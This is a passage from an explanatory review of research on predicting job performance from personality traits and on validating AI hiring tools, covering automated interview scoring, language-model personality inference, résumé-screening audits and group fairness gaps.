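*Occupational characteristics moderate personality–performance relations in major occupational groups* (Wilmot and Ones, 2021) combined 15 meta-analyses covering 539 studies and 89,639 workers in nine occupational groups. Conscientiousness predicted performance in most of the groups. Agreeableness predicted it better in healthcare, and extraversion predicted it better in sales and management, according to the University of Arkansas' *Personality Traits Predict Performance Differently Across Different Jobs*. Traits predicted performance best in moderately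 complex jobs. There were fewer than two meta-analyses per group on average, so some of the results for individual groups probably depend heavily on one research team's choices.

Wilmot and Ones also checked whether occupational experts can tell which traits a job needs. In seven of the nine groups, the two traits that experts rated highest were also the two that predicted performance best. Conscientiousness is an easy first guess, which makes this result less impressive, and an expert who got it right would have a one-in-four chance of guessing the second trait from the remaining four. Seven out of nine is still far better than chance, and it supports Tett and Christiansen's advice to choose traits by analysing the job.

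Corrected figures for different jobs can be misleading. Morgeson and colleagues list results from two 1998 meta-analyses, one of salespeople and one of jobs that involve dealing with other people:

| Trait | Sales, observed | Sales, corrected | Dealing with people, observed | Dealing with people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .11 | .21 | .17 | .23 |
| Extraversion | .09 | .18 | .09 | .12 |

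The observed correlation between extraversion and job performance is .09 both in sales and in the other jobs. The corrected correlation is about 50% higher in sales, so the whole difference comes from the corrections. For conscientiousness, the observed correlations differ clearly, but the corrections almost remove the difference. An employer reading only the corrected figures would need to know whether salespeople's performance ratings really were that much less reliable, or their personality scores that much more restricted in range.

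The evidence for agreeableness doesn't have this problem. Agreeableness had an observed correlation of .14 with job performance in jobs that involve dealing with people, compared with an average of .07 across four occupational groups in Hurtz and Donovan's meta-analysis. This fits the finding for healthcare.

The Canadian Psychological Association's *Pre-employment Personality Assessment in Personnel Selection* (2025) similarly advises employers that conscientiousness is helpful in nearly every job and that the usefulness of other traits is likely to depend on the job's requirements.

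### Other countries and later years in the job

Much of the research comes from North America. Salgado's 1997 meta-analysis covered countries in the European Community and found a corrected correlation of .25 between conscientiousness and job performance. Deeper Signals, a test vendor, presents this as evidence that the relationship isn't specific to one culture. Before correction, Salgado's figure was .10, slightly below the .13 that Barrick and Mount had found. Whether the correlation looks slightly higher or lower in Europe therefore depends on the corrections, and the study provides no evidence about Asia, Africa or Latin America.

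*Personality, capability, and context* (Alnafisah, 2026) reviewed 43 studies from 16 countries and again found conscientiousness to be the strongest predictor. It sorts findings into themes and does not pool correlations, so it can't show how much validity differs between countries.

Alnafisah also argues that traits alone are a poor guide in workplaces where technology and roles keep changing. The review proposes a model in which performance also depends on capabilities, such as adaptability, and on context. The model is plausible, but the review doesn't test it. The last step of the analysis fitted the findings to the model, and only five of the 43 studies were experiments or followed people over time.

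One study in the review, by Zheng and colleagues, found that conscientiousness helped early on, while openness mattered more for long-term growth and innovation. Hurtz and Donovan's results don't easily fit a simple version of that pattern. Conscientiousness correlated at only .02 with performance in training, which normally comes first, and at .15 with performance on the job. The training figure is based on just 741 people, and passing a course is different from doing the work. Still, the gap suggests that an employer who uses training results as the label could choose different people from one who uses later ratings.

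### From a published average to one employer

Suppose the parcel company wants to apply the published validity of .21 for conscientiousness to its own applicants. If four fifths of the studies behind that figure tested employees, and validity drops among applicants by the proportions that Loy and colleagues found, the figure for applicants would be about .17 using the unmatched studies or .11 using the matched ones. The correlations with one supervisor's actual ratings would be about .13 and .08, respectively.

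Those correlations are very hard for a single company to confirm with its own data. Morgeson and colleagues calculated that a company would need 193 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .20. Detecting a correlation of .13 would take about 460 people, and .08 would take about 1,200. Many employers never hire that many people for one job.

These figures are also only averages across workplaces. In the revised estimates, the validity of conscientiousness ranged from .02 to .40 in the middle 80 percent of workplaces. If it varies as much among applicants, around an average of .14, it would be zero or negative in roughly one workplace in six.

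A small local study is still useful if the company combines it with the published evidence. Suppose the company expects a correlation of about .11 with its supervisors' ratings but finds .05 among 200 applicants it hired. With that sample size, the chance error is about .07, while true correlations differ between workplaces by about .11. The local result should therefore get nearly three quarters of the weight, which gives a best estimate of about .07. With only 50 hires, it would get less than 40 percent of the weight, and the estimate would be about .09.

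Loy and colleagues recommend that employers use evidence from low-stakes settings only until they have results from people who had a reason to make a good impression. For traits other than conscientiousness, even this provisional evidence should come from the closest occupational group available, because an average across all jobs may have the wrong sign.

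## Validation studies of automated interviews and personality inference

Because applicants can exaggerate on a personality questionnaire, some employers use software that scores their interview answers instead. Most studies of this software compare its scores with human ratings of the same answers or with interviewees' descriptions of themselves. The scores agree fairly well with the human ratings, but usually much less well with the self-descriptions. There is less evidence on whether the scores predict job performance, and much of it comes from a company that sells automated interviews.

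### How software scores an interview

Suppose the parcel company asks applicants to record a two-minute answer to "Tell us about a time you had to meet a tight deadline." Software transcribes the speech and measures features such as word count, how often the applicant says "team", how loudly they speak and how much they smile. A model fitted to earlier interviews then combines these measurements into a score.

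Newer tools can skip the list of features. The company gives the transcript to a large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, and asks it to rate the speaker's conscientiousness from 1 to 5. Researchers call this zero-shot scoring when the instructions include no examples of scored answers.

Developers usually train or check the software against one of three labels:

- A self-report score comes from a personality questionnaire that the speaker filled in.
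- An observer's personality rating comes from somebody who watched the recording and judged, for example, how organised the speaker seemed.
- An interviewer's rating grades the answer itself, usually for a skill such as teamwork or problem solving.

None of these labels measures job performance, so a model could predict any of them very accurately and still be useless for predicting how well someone will work.

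A correlation of .66 between a model's scores and interviewers' ratings does not show whether the scores predict job performance. In the revised estimates by Sackett and colleagues, human ratings of structured interviews correlate at .32 with job performance before correction. If the company's interviewers' ratings predict performance that well, and the model's scores add no information about performance beyond what the ratings contain, the scores should correlate with performance at about .66 × .32 = .21. If the ratings reflect only how confidently candidates speak, and confident speakers do no better at the work, the expected correlation is zero.

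Interviewers' individual quirks partly cancel out over thousands of ratings, as supervisors' quirks do, but the model may learn a preference that all the interviewers share, such as a preference for a certain accent.

### Models trained on mock interviews

The choice of label made a large difference in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021), which used 1,073 mock interviews with students and online workers. Most participants filled in a Big Five questionnaire, and at least three observers watched each recording and rated the person on the same traits.

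The researchers trained some models on self-reports and others on observers' ratings, using what people said, how they sounded and how their faces moved. They then tested the models on people left out of the training. Predictions from models trained on observers' ratings correlated with those ratings at .41 on average, while predictions from models trained on self-reports correlated with self-reports at only .10.

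When the researchers applied the models to interviews with different questions, the average correlations were .37 and .07. The correlation for self-reported conscientiousness was .04. An employer that writes its own interview questions for a ready-made tool would be in a similar position.

| Trait | Observers and self-reports | Model and observers | Same model, second interview | Different model, second interview |
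|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .33 | .65 | .70 | .66 |
| Conscientiousness | .09 | .42 | .65 | .53 |
| Openness | .15 | .35 | .52 | .31 |
| Agreeableness | .30 | .34 | .43 | .19 |
| Emotional stability | .20 | .27 | .23 | .05 |

The last three columns are for models trained on observers' ratings. The data in the last two columns come from 99 students who did the same interview twice, about two weeks apart on average. In the final column, one model scored the first interview and another model, trained on different people, scored the second. Using different models made little difference for extraversion, but for emotional stability the two sets of scores were almost unrelated.

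The software is probably not the main reason for the poor match with self-reports. The human observers' ratings agreed with self-reported conscientiousness at only .09, so software that copied those ratings perfectly would have matched the self-reports no better. A few minutes of video may contain little information about how organised someone is, or people may describe themselves inaccurately.

School grades offer a rough check on whether self-reports or observers' ratings measure conscientiousness more accurately, because conscientious pupils tend to get better grades. In the two student samples, self-reported conscientiousness correlated with high-school grades at .22 and .25. The observers' ratings correlated with grades at .09 and .10, and the models' scores at between .09 and .21. The students reported their own grades, which may have slightly raised the correlations for self-reported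 conscientiousness. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that the observers judged the students' conscientiousness more accurately than the students did.

The observers may partly have been rating how articulate people were. Their conscientiousness ratings correlated at .17 and .19 with verbal scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, while self-reported conscientiousness was almost unrelated to those scores. The models also gave higher conscientiousness scores to people who used more long words.

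Hickman and colleagues say the models predicted academic outcomes. This is true of high-school grades and admission test scores, but none of the models' trait scores had a statistically significant correlation with college grades. The researchers say employers need evidence about outcomes such as job performance and turnover to justify using these tools.

Personality models trained on other kinds of text may transfer to interviews even less well. In 2019, Hickman and colleagues applied a model trained on Twitter posts to mock interviews and found no evidence that it measured extraversion or conscientiousness.

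### Longer answers and higher scores

In all three sets of mock interviews, the models gave higher extraversion and conscientiousness scores to people who said more. That makes sense for extraversion, since talkativeness is part of the trait. It is harder to justify for conscientiousness, although careful people may give fuller answers.

The same pattern appeared among real applicants. In *Validity evidence for personality scores from algorithms trained on low-stakes verbal data*, Stevenor, Hickman and colleagues (2024) trained models on interviews that didn't affect anyone's chances of a job, then applied them to 107 applicants. The scores matched interviewers' ratings better than they matched the applicants' own ratings or those of their references. For every trait except emotional stability, the scores also correlated strongly with the number of words the applicant said.

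That happened even though the software used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and not just which words it contains. An applicant who learned about the pattern could try to raise their score by talking longer. An employer can easily check for this problem by counting the words in each answer. If the word count predicts performance as well as the software's score does, the software adds very little.

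### Tests against performance at work

Stevenor and colleagues also compared the scores with supervisors' later ratings of job performance, but for only 25 people. They found weak to moderate correlations, none statistically significant. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant. If the observed correlation were .20, the true one could plausibly be between −.21 and .55, so the follow-up can't establish whether the tool is useful.

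*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, reports a much larger test. Four of the five authors worked at HireVue, which sells automated interviews, and the fifth was at Utah State University. Their software scores 15 competencies, which are skills and habits that matter at work, such as adaptability and dependability.

To create the labels, HireVue hired 30 people and trained them to grade real applicants' answers on a five-point scale, with descriptions of weak, middling and excellent answers. At least two of them graded each answer. The models used only the words of the answers, not voices or faces. The models' scores correlated with the average human rating at .66. When people applied again, typically a week or two later, their two sets of scores correlated at .72.

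The 15 competency scores overlap a lot, with an average correlation of .58. For 13 of them, the software's score correlated significantly more strongly with human ratings of the same competency than with the software's scores for other competencies. Communication was the clearest exception, with a correlation of .74 with the software's other scores and only .66 with human ratings of communication.

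One likely reason is that the developers first tuned a language model to predict communication ratings, then used its output as features for all 15 competencies. The separate scores an employer sees for dependability and teamwork may both largely reflect how well the applicant talks.

Liff and colleagues then compared the scores with performance at five organisations:

| Workers | Measure of performance | People | Correlation |
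|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance sales staff at a call centre | Revenue relative to marketing cost | 228 | .27 |
| Call-centre staff at a sports retailer | Mix of supervisors' evaluations, adherence to standards and customer surveys | 165 | .23 |
| Insurance call-centre staff | Customer satisfaction survey | 259 | .26 |
| Maintenance workers at a manufacturer | Supervisor's rating | 292 | .20 |
| Insurance call-centre staff | Supervisor's rating | 180 | .23 |

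The average, weighted by the number of people, is .24. If chance were the only source of error, the true figure would be between about .18 and .29. The average is lower than the .32 for human-scored structured interviews, but close to the .21 expected from software trained to copy human raters if its scores correlate .66 with theirs.

The result is better evidence than agreement with interviewers, and it doesn't rest entirely on supervisors' opinions because it also draws on sales revenue and customer surveys. Range restriction may have lowered the correlations if some of the employers used the scores to hire, and the researchers did not correct for it.

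However, four of the five groups worked in call centres, where speaking clearly is a large part of the job, so an interview scored on the words candidates use resembles a sample of that work. The maintenance workers are a useful exception, but they come from one company, whose supervisors rated them on a scale with only three points.

The study also has no human ratings of these 1,124 people's interviews, so it can't show whether the software predicted performance better or worse than trained interviewers would have from the same answers.

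A vendor with many clients may also have many results to choose from when it publishes. Even if the true correlation were the same in all five places, chance would produce five correlations this similar only about one time in 13. That is weak evidence of selective reporting. A replication by researchers with no stake in the product would be more informative.

### Language models that read interviews

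Early tests of language models used text that people had written for other reasons. For *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), researchers gave Facebook status updates to ChatGPT in batches of 20, asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits and averaged the results. According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), the correlations with self-reports were between .29 and .33.

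*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* also describes a later study of ChatGPT-4 that found correlations of roughly .25 to .40 with other written text. In that study, the model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, so an employer could not rely on keeping only the high-confidence scores.

Results from spoken interviews have mostly been worse. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, collected 555 interviews in which American adults talked about their daily lives and recent emotional experiences. Of the interviewees, 518 had usable answers to a ten-statement personality questionnaire. The researchers had three language models score the transcripts without any training examples.

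GPT-4.1 Mini did best, with a correlation of .25 for conscientiousness. No model exceeded .15 on any other trait. Meta's Llama 3.3 had a slightly negative correlation for extraversion, at −.10. Asking the models to reason step by step before scoring did not make them more accurate.

After allowing for chance, the models' agreement with people's actual answers to single statements was close to zero. Their predictions were usually within one point on the five-point scale, but this could give too good an impression, because a program that always answered 3 would be within one point for everybody who had chosen 2, 3 or 4.

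The scores also barely changed when the researchers ran a related model, GPT-4o Mini, three times on the same transcripts. This shows that the software scores the same transcript consistently, but not that people would get the same score in a later interview, which the earlier study tested with a second mock interview.

Models trained on these interviews still predicted personality only weakly. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) two models on part of the data and also tried predicting the traits from embeddings. Every correlation stayed below .26, though a few hundred interviews is a small training set.

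A newer model, GPT-5 mini, did no better. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* reports correlations of .16 for conscientiousness and −.09 for extraversion on 518 interviews.

These studies may underestimate what language models can do. The questionnaire had only two statements per trait, so its scores contain a lot of random error. The interviews were about emotional events rather than behaviour at work, and several of the models were small, cheap versions from 2025. The correlation of .25 for conscientiousness is well above the .09 that human observers achieved in the mock interviews, although the people and questions were different.

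Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) found much better results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, which tested seven commercial models on streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores matched self-reports about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better. Averaging all the models' scores worked best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health.

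What people talked about probably explains part of the difference. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that questions designed to bring out a particular trait gave more accurate scores than general ones, because people's answers contained more information about that trait. In their data, zero-shot scoring matched self-reports least well and fine-tuned models matched them best. Neither Wright's diaries nor Zhu's interviews came from job applicants, so an employer can't assume that either result applies to its own applicants.

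As in the mock interviews, Chawota and colleagues found that readers' ratings of an answer were much easier to predict than the writer's self-reported personality. When they trained models to predict human ratings of the text, the correlation averaged .83.

### A chatbot that asks job interview questions

In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues used a language model in a way closer to how an employer might. A chatbot asked 130 students and 88 working adults 15 questions about past behaviour, such as how they had dealt with colleagues. Llama 3.1 and three human raters scored the typed answers using the same descriptions of good and bad behaviour.

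The model's scores correlated with the human ratings at .68 for students and .73 for working adults. But the human ratings did not reliably match people's self-reports. For conscientiousness, the correlation between human ratings and self-reports was .35 among students and about zero among working adults.

People typed an average of 48 words per answer, compared with 166 in an earlier set of spoken interviews with the same questions. The model agreed less well with human raters (.48) in a pilot on those spoken interviews. This could be because the raters had met the candidates in person or because the transcripts were translated from Swiss German.

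Adding the model's scores to people's self-reported traits did not significantly improve the prediction of job performance. In both groups, however, the model's agreeableness scores did improve the prediction of citizenship behaviour, such as helping new colleagues.

Participants reported all of these outcomes themselves. The performance measure had three statements, including "I am very competent at what I do." Self-ratings of performance agree poorly with supervisors' ratings, so this is weak evidence either way about how well people did their jobs.

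A model can learn something about a person's traits without becoming better at predicting what that person will do. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), an AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about moral and social dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers from the transcripts.

The model scored 40 percent with the full transcripts and 39 percent with no information about the person. Always guessing the most common answer scored 41 percent. Yet the transcripts helped the model identify self-reported Myers-Briggs type, which sorts personalities into 16 groups. Dilemmas are very different from sorting parcels, and 46 people is a small sample, but the study suggests that accurate trait scores should not be treated as proof that a tool predicts behaviour.

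### From a trait score to job performance

Suppose the parcel company buys a tool whose conscientiousness scores correlate at .30 with applicants' questionnaire scores, and the questionnaire scores correlate at .20 with job performance. People who score one standard deviation higher on the tool will average .30 of a standard deviation higher on the questionnaire. Each standard deviation on the questionnaire goes with .20 of a standard deviation in performance. If the tool is related to performance only through the questionnaire score, its correlation with performance is therefore:

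.30 × .20 = .06

At a correlation of .06 with job performance, about 52 of every 100 people in the top half of the tool's scores would be above-average performers, compared with 56 for the questionnaire. If the company hired the top-scoring 10 percent, the average hire would perform about .11 standard deviations above the average applicant with the tool, compared with .35 with the questionnaire.

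The same calculation gives .05 for the GPT-4.1 Mini scores, .03 for the GPT-5 mini scores, and less than .01 for the models that Hickman and colleagues trained on self-reports and applied to new interviews.

The real correlation could be higher if the tool also picks up something else that matters for the job. The full formula is:

correlation with performance = *a* × *b* + √(1 − *a*²) × *s*

Here *a* is the correlation between the tool and the questionnaire (.30), *b* is the correlation between the questionnaire and performance (.20), and *s* is the correlation between performance and the part of the tool's score that is unrelated to the questionnaire. The simple calculation assumes *s* is zero. If *s* is .20, the tool's correlation with performance rises from .06 to .25.

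That might happen if the score partly reflects verbal ability or knowledge of the job. In a call centre, speaking well could easily have this effect. But then about three quarters of the tool's correlation with performance would come from something other than self-reported conscientiousness. The score would be useful but misleadingly named, and a rejected applicant might wrongly conclude that the software had rated them as disorganised.

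Errors in the questionnaire can also make the simple calculation too low. Suppose the questionnaire has a reliability of .70 and the tool's scores are related to the underlying trait but not to the questionnaire's random errors. Both known correlations are then too small, and the expected correlation with performance is .06 ÷ .70, or about .09. The difference could be larger if applicants exaggerate on the questionnaire but can't do so as easily in an interview, though researchers don't yet know how well applicants can fake these interviews.

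A higher correlation with supervisors' ratings doesn't always mean the tool is better, since the tool and the supervisors may both give higher scores to people who talk well. *s* can also be negative. For example, a tool that rates long answers highly might give higher scores to people who chat too much in a job that requires concentration.

The .30 and the .20 alone are compatible with any correlation between the tool's scores and performance from about −.87 to .99. Extreme values are very unlikely in practice, but the two numbers can't replace a direct comparison of scores with performance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .24, like the average that Liff and colleagues found, the parcel company would need performance records for about 130 people. For a correlation of .06, it would need about 2,200.

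## Outside audits and tests of screening tools

Researchers outside a company almost never have performance records for its workers, so they can't check whether a hiring tool's scores predict good work. They can still buy access to the tool, give it altered applications and see how the scores change. If the same résumé gets a different score in another file format, the score depends partly on something unrelated to the applicant.

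### Two personality tools and 94 students

*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that estimate personality from a résumé or social media profile. The researchers bought subscriptions for about $3,000 and ran the tests between November 2020 and September 2021. After a week, Humantic AI noticed the audit and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined in order to stay independent, though this meant giving up a chance to see the company's data and models.

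The participants were 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University. Of these, 89 supplied a résumé and 92 a LinkedIn profile. Both tools gave each student scores for dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, the four traits of a scheme called DiSC, and Humantic AI also gave Big Five scores. (The DiSC website itself advises against using the scheme to screen applicants.)

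The researchers tried to change one thing at a time and then compared the students' scores before and after. Their main measure was the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. They required at least .90, a textbook minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals. They also checked whether scores rose or fell overall, and added up how far each person's scores had moved.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
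|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | .82 to .92 | .98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | not tested | .08 to .69 |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of the résumé | .23 to .53 | .18 to .71 |
| Same résumé scored again a month later | identical | .96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile scored again 7 to 10 months later | .53 to .87 | .23 to .77 |

Each range runs from the least stable trait to the most stable. The file-format results are not a fair comparison of the two products, because Crystal's test used PDF and plain text, while Humantic AI's used PDF and Word.

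Crystal's PDF and plain-text scores correlated least for dominance, at .82. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, switching every applicant from PDF to plain text would replace about 40 of the 100 people an employer shortlisted for dominance from a pool of 1,000. Using a PDF instead of plain text doubled some students' steadiness scores, from around 30 to around 60, and halved others'.

Humantic AI had trouble with LinkedIn addresses because, when a résumé contained one, it apparently ignored the résumé and scored the LinkedIn profile instead. It also saved the email address on the résumé and returned the same personality profile whenever that address appeared again, even on an otherwise blank page. In one case it linked a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference.

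Both products let employers rank people scored from a résumé against people scored from a LinkedIn profile, so disagreement between the two kinds of score matters, even though some is reasonable because the texts differ. Among the 27 students whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn, the correlations between Humantic AI's two sets of scores ranged from −.31 to .30, which in such a small sample is compatible with no relationship.

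The results over 7 to 10 months are weaker evidence against the tools, because students may have updated their profiles in the meantime. The sample was also small and included only technical students at one university. The audit tested software from 2020 and 2021, which either company may have changed since. Most later stability tests have examined language models.

### What stability can and can't establish

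The attenuation formula gives a rough estimate of how much unstable scores reduce a tool's accuracy. If a trait correlates with job performance at .25, and two versions of a person's score are equally good measurements with independent errors, a tool with a reliability of .82 would correlate with performance at about .23, and one with a reliability of .23 at only about .12. Crystal's file-format problem would therefore reduce average accuracy only slightly, while switching between résumés and LinkedIn profiles could halve it.

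The .90 standard is strict, and supervisors' ratings, with a reliability of .52 to .65, would fall well short of it. But two supervisors may disagree because they have seen different work, whereas a file format contains no information about the applicant.

Passing a stability test proves much less than failing one, because a reliable score can still be invalid. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each of 17 occupations, 102 in all. They presented each candidate's qualifications in five ways, including a wordier version, a more polished one and one with the layout errors that software makes when it extracts text from a file. A checking program rejected versions that changed the facts.

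Two simple keyword-matching programs changed their choice between two candidates in only 4 and 5 percent of comparisons, but they gave the stronger candidate the higher score only 49 and 48 percent of the time. The most accurate language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, did so 78 percent of the time but changed its choice in 30 percent of comparisons.

The 30 percent figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because about a fifth of the comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, where a change does no obvious harm. Moving from a tie to a slight preference also counted as a change. But even if every comparison between equals changed, about 12 percent of the others must have changed too. All six models were small, and larger ones may well be more consistent.

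Tests for bias can also miss whether a tool is able to judge applicants' qualifications. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) gave eight companies' chatbots identical résumés under names that suggest different races and genders. Webster separately tested whether the chatbots could tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience, and several of those that seemed relatively unbiased could not. A tool that gives every applicant 80 out of 100 treats all groups equally but doesn't help an employer choose among them.

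### Choosing the better-qualified résumé

To test whether a tool can recognise a good candidate, researchers need pairs of candidates where they know how the two compare. Earlier studies often relied on recruiters' ratings or past hiring decisions, which may be wrong. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) made their own pairs instead.

The researchers started from 186 real job advertisements and used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications. The models then wrote a basic résumé that met exactly the requirements. The researchers had the models create a worse candidate by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and a better one by adding the same number of preferred qualifications. One candidate in each pair therefore had all of the other's qualifications and at least one more.

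Nine language models then chose between the candidates or declined to choose. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model picked the better-qualified candidate. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one set of résumés and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the other, and each range shows a model's results on the two sets.

| Model | One difference | Two differences | Three differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93 | 97–99 | 99 |
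| GPT-5 | 83–90 | 93–98 | 98–99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88 | 94–96 | 98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82 | 93–97 | 96–99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84 | 90–96 | 95–99 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73 | 84–93 | 91–95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67 | 74–77 | 73–81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59 | 74–90 | 86–97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50 | 66–77 | 76–88 |

When two candidates differed by one qualification, Llama 3.3 70B chose the stronger one less than half the time. Across the whole test, 94 percent of its errors were refusals to choose. If that share also held for these hardest pairs, it was right about 94 percent of the time when it did choose. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on these pairs but is the worse screener, because about two thirds of its errors were choices of the weaker candidate.

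The models' scores fell by an average of 9 percentage points when Castleman and colleagues started from real résumés posted on Reddit. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger and newer ones generally did better, so current models would probably score higher.

Other pairs had equal qualifications but different signs of race or gender, such as names or awards. The right answer was to decline to choose, but most models chose anyway in more than 10 percent of these pairs. When the researchers made them choose, the models picked white men least often, although GPT-5's choices were close to even.

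Castleman and colleagues call the percentages in the table "criterion validity". Psychologists would expect that term to mean a correlation with job performance, but the study has no measure of performance because the candidates don't exist. It tests whether a model can match a résumé to a job advertisement. If the parcel company advertises for drivers with forklift certificates, but certified drivers are no better at the job, a model could score 100 percent without helping the company hire better workers. The researchers describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient. A low score is more informative, because a tool that overlooks a missing requirement is unlikely to detect anything subtler.

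### A tool that looked fair on average

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, uses records from pymetrics, whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. The software seemed fair overall but not for particular jobs. Stanford HAI announced the research in May 2026 in *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, and Dunham (2026) reported on it in June in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

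The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

To build a model for a position, pymetrics had at least 50 current employees play the games, then trained the model to distinguish them from random profiles in its database. The label was therefore membership in a group of staff the employer had chosen, which measures good work only if the employer chose good performers. On average, the models recommended about 58 percent of applicants.

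Across all positions, pymetrics' screening tools recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants. The impact ratio, one group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, was .90. US guidelines generally treat a ratio below .80 as a warning sign if chance is unlikely to explain it. An earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers, which also combined the positions, found no such gap.

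An invented example shows how combining two jobs can hide a problem in one of them:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 of 500 | 275 of 500 | .92 |
| Office | 175 of 500 | 250 of 500 | .70 |
| Both | 475 of 1,000 | 525 of 1,000 | .90 |

When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions had a ratio below .80 for Black applicants and 5.3 percent had one for Asian applicants. These figures count only gaps that were statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. Without the correction, they would be 17.6 and 8.5 percent. Only 0.5 percent of positions had such a gap for white applicants, so the overall figure probably hid the large gaps more by mixing them with small ones than by offsetting them with gaps in the opposite direction.

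Dunham writes that 26 percent of Black applicants applied to a position with such a gap. In the paper, 26 percent is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to such positions, and 31 percent is the share of Black applicants who applied to at least one. About 60 percent of all applicants did not report their race, so the true number of affected positions could be larger.

The study also found that the same people tended to get rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none of them. If each decision were independent and every position rejected the average 42 percent, the figure would be about 3 percent. Part of the reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days and that 42 of its models served more than one employer. The Mexican retention models, by contrast, ranked applicants in almost unrelated orders.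 Every pymetrics model used random profiles from one database for comparison, which may have made the models more alike.

Neither finding shows that the models were inaccurate. An accurate tool should reject an applicant for four similar jobs if they would do badly in all of them, and a gap between groups could occur whether or not the predictions were good. Bommasani and colleagues did not know how good the applicants were, how well the models predicted performance, or how employers used the recommendations.

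### What vendors have disclosed

The companies that sell these tools are better placed than outsiders to test them, but few have published the results. Raghavan and colleagues searched 18 vendors' websites in 2019 and found that 15 mentioned bias, at least in passing. Only five gave any information about validation, and two of those said only that they had done it. Another of the five, pymetrics, offered a small case study. Good&Co published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questionnaire, but nothing similar for the algorithm that used the answers to recommend people for "culture fit".

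Vendors may have shown more to paying clients. They also had a legal reason to focus on bias, because US guidelines require an employer to validate a test only if it selects groups at substantially different rates.

Vendors' accuracy claims were hard to interpret. Rhea and colleagues found that, at the time of their audit, Crystal advertised 80 percent accuracy, based partly on users' ratings of their own profiles, and Humantic AI advertised 80 to 100 percent. Neither company explained how it calculated its figures.

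The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited several providers and published its findings in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). According to *AI in recruitment*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, providers had usually tested their tools for accuracy, but they had no standard measure or threshold. One provider's threshold was "at least better than random". Another may have tested its tool on the same data it had used for training, which can make a model look more accurate than it is.

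Most of the providers had trained and tested their tools on candidate information from recruiters, so some of the accuracy tests may measure only how well a tool copied recruiters' decisions.

### What auditors would need from employers

The pymetrics study comes close to having the data for a proper test. The vendor had the scores, but the employers would have had any records of how the hires performed, and nobody connected the two. To do so, auditors would need employers to supply:

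- the score each applicant received, including those the employer rejected, with the date and the version of the software
- the label the developer trained the model on, and an account of who chose it
- later performance records for the people hired, preferably ratings from two supervisors or a count of output
- a note of whether those supervisors had seen the scores
- the reasons for hiring people with low scores, or better still, some low scorers hired at random, because of the selective labels problem

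The employer would also have to keep records by job, because a pooled result could hide a tool that works for one job and fails for another, just as the pooled impact ratio hid gaps between groups.

Even large employers would have trouble hiring enough people for one position to test whether a tool predicts performance. In the pymetrics data, the average position received about 2,400 applications. If employers hired one applicant in 50, they would hire 48 people per position, but they would need about 130 to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of .24 with performance. The average employer had 11 positions, so it would hire about 540 people in total. If it measured performance the same way across those jobs, that would be enough to detect an average correlation of about .12.

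Detecting a correlation of .06, as in the earlier example of a tool that infers conscientiousness, would take about 2,200 hires, so four or five such employers would have to agree on a measure of performance and share their records with someone independent. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, partly because they worry that findings like theirs will make vendors less willing to share data voluntarily. Such a rule would have to cover employers as well as vendors for researchers to test whether the tools predict job performance.

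## How errors in the label distort fairness measures

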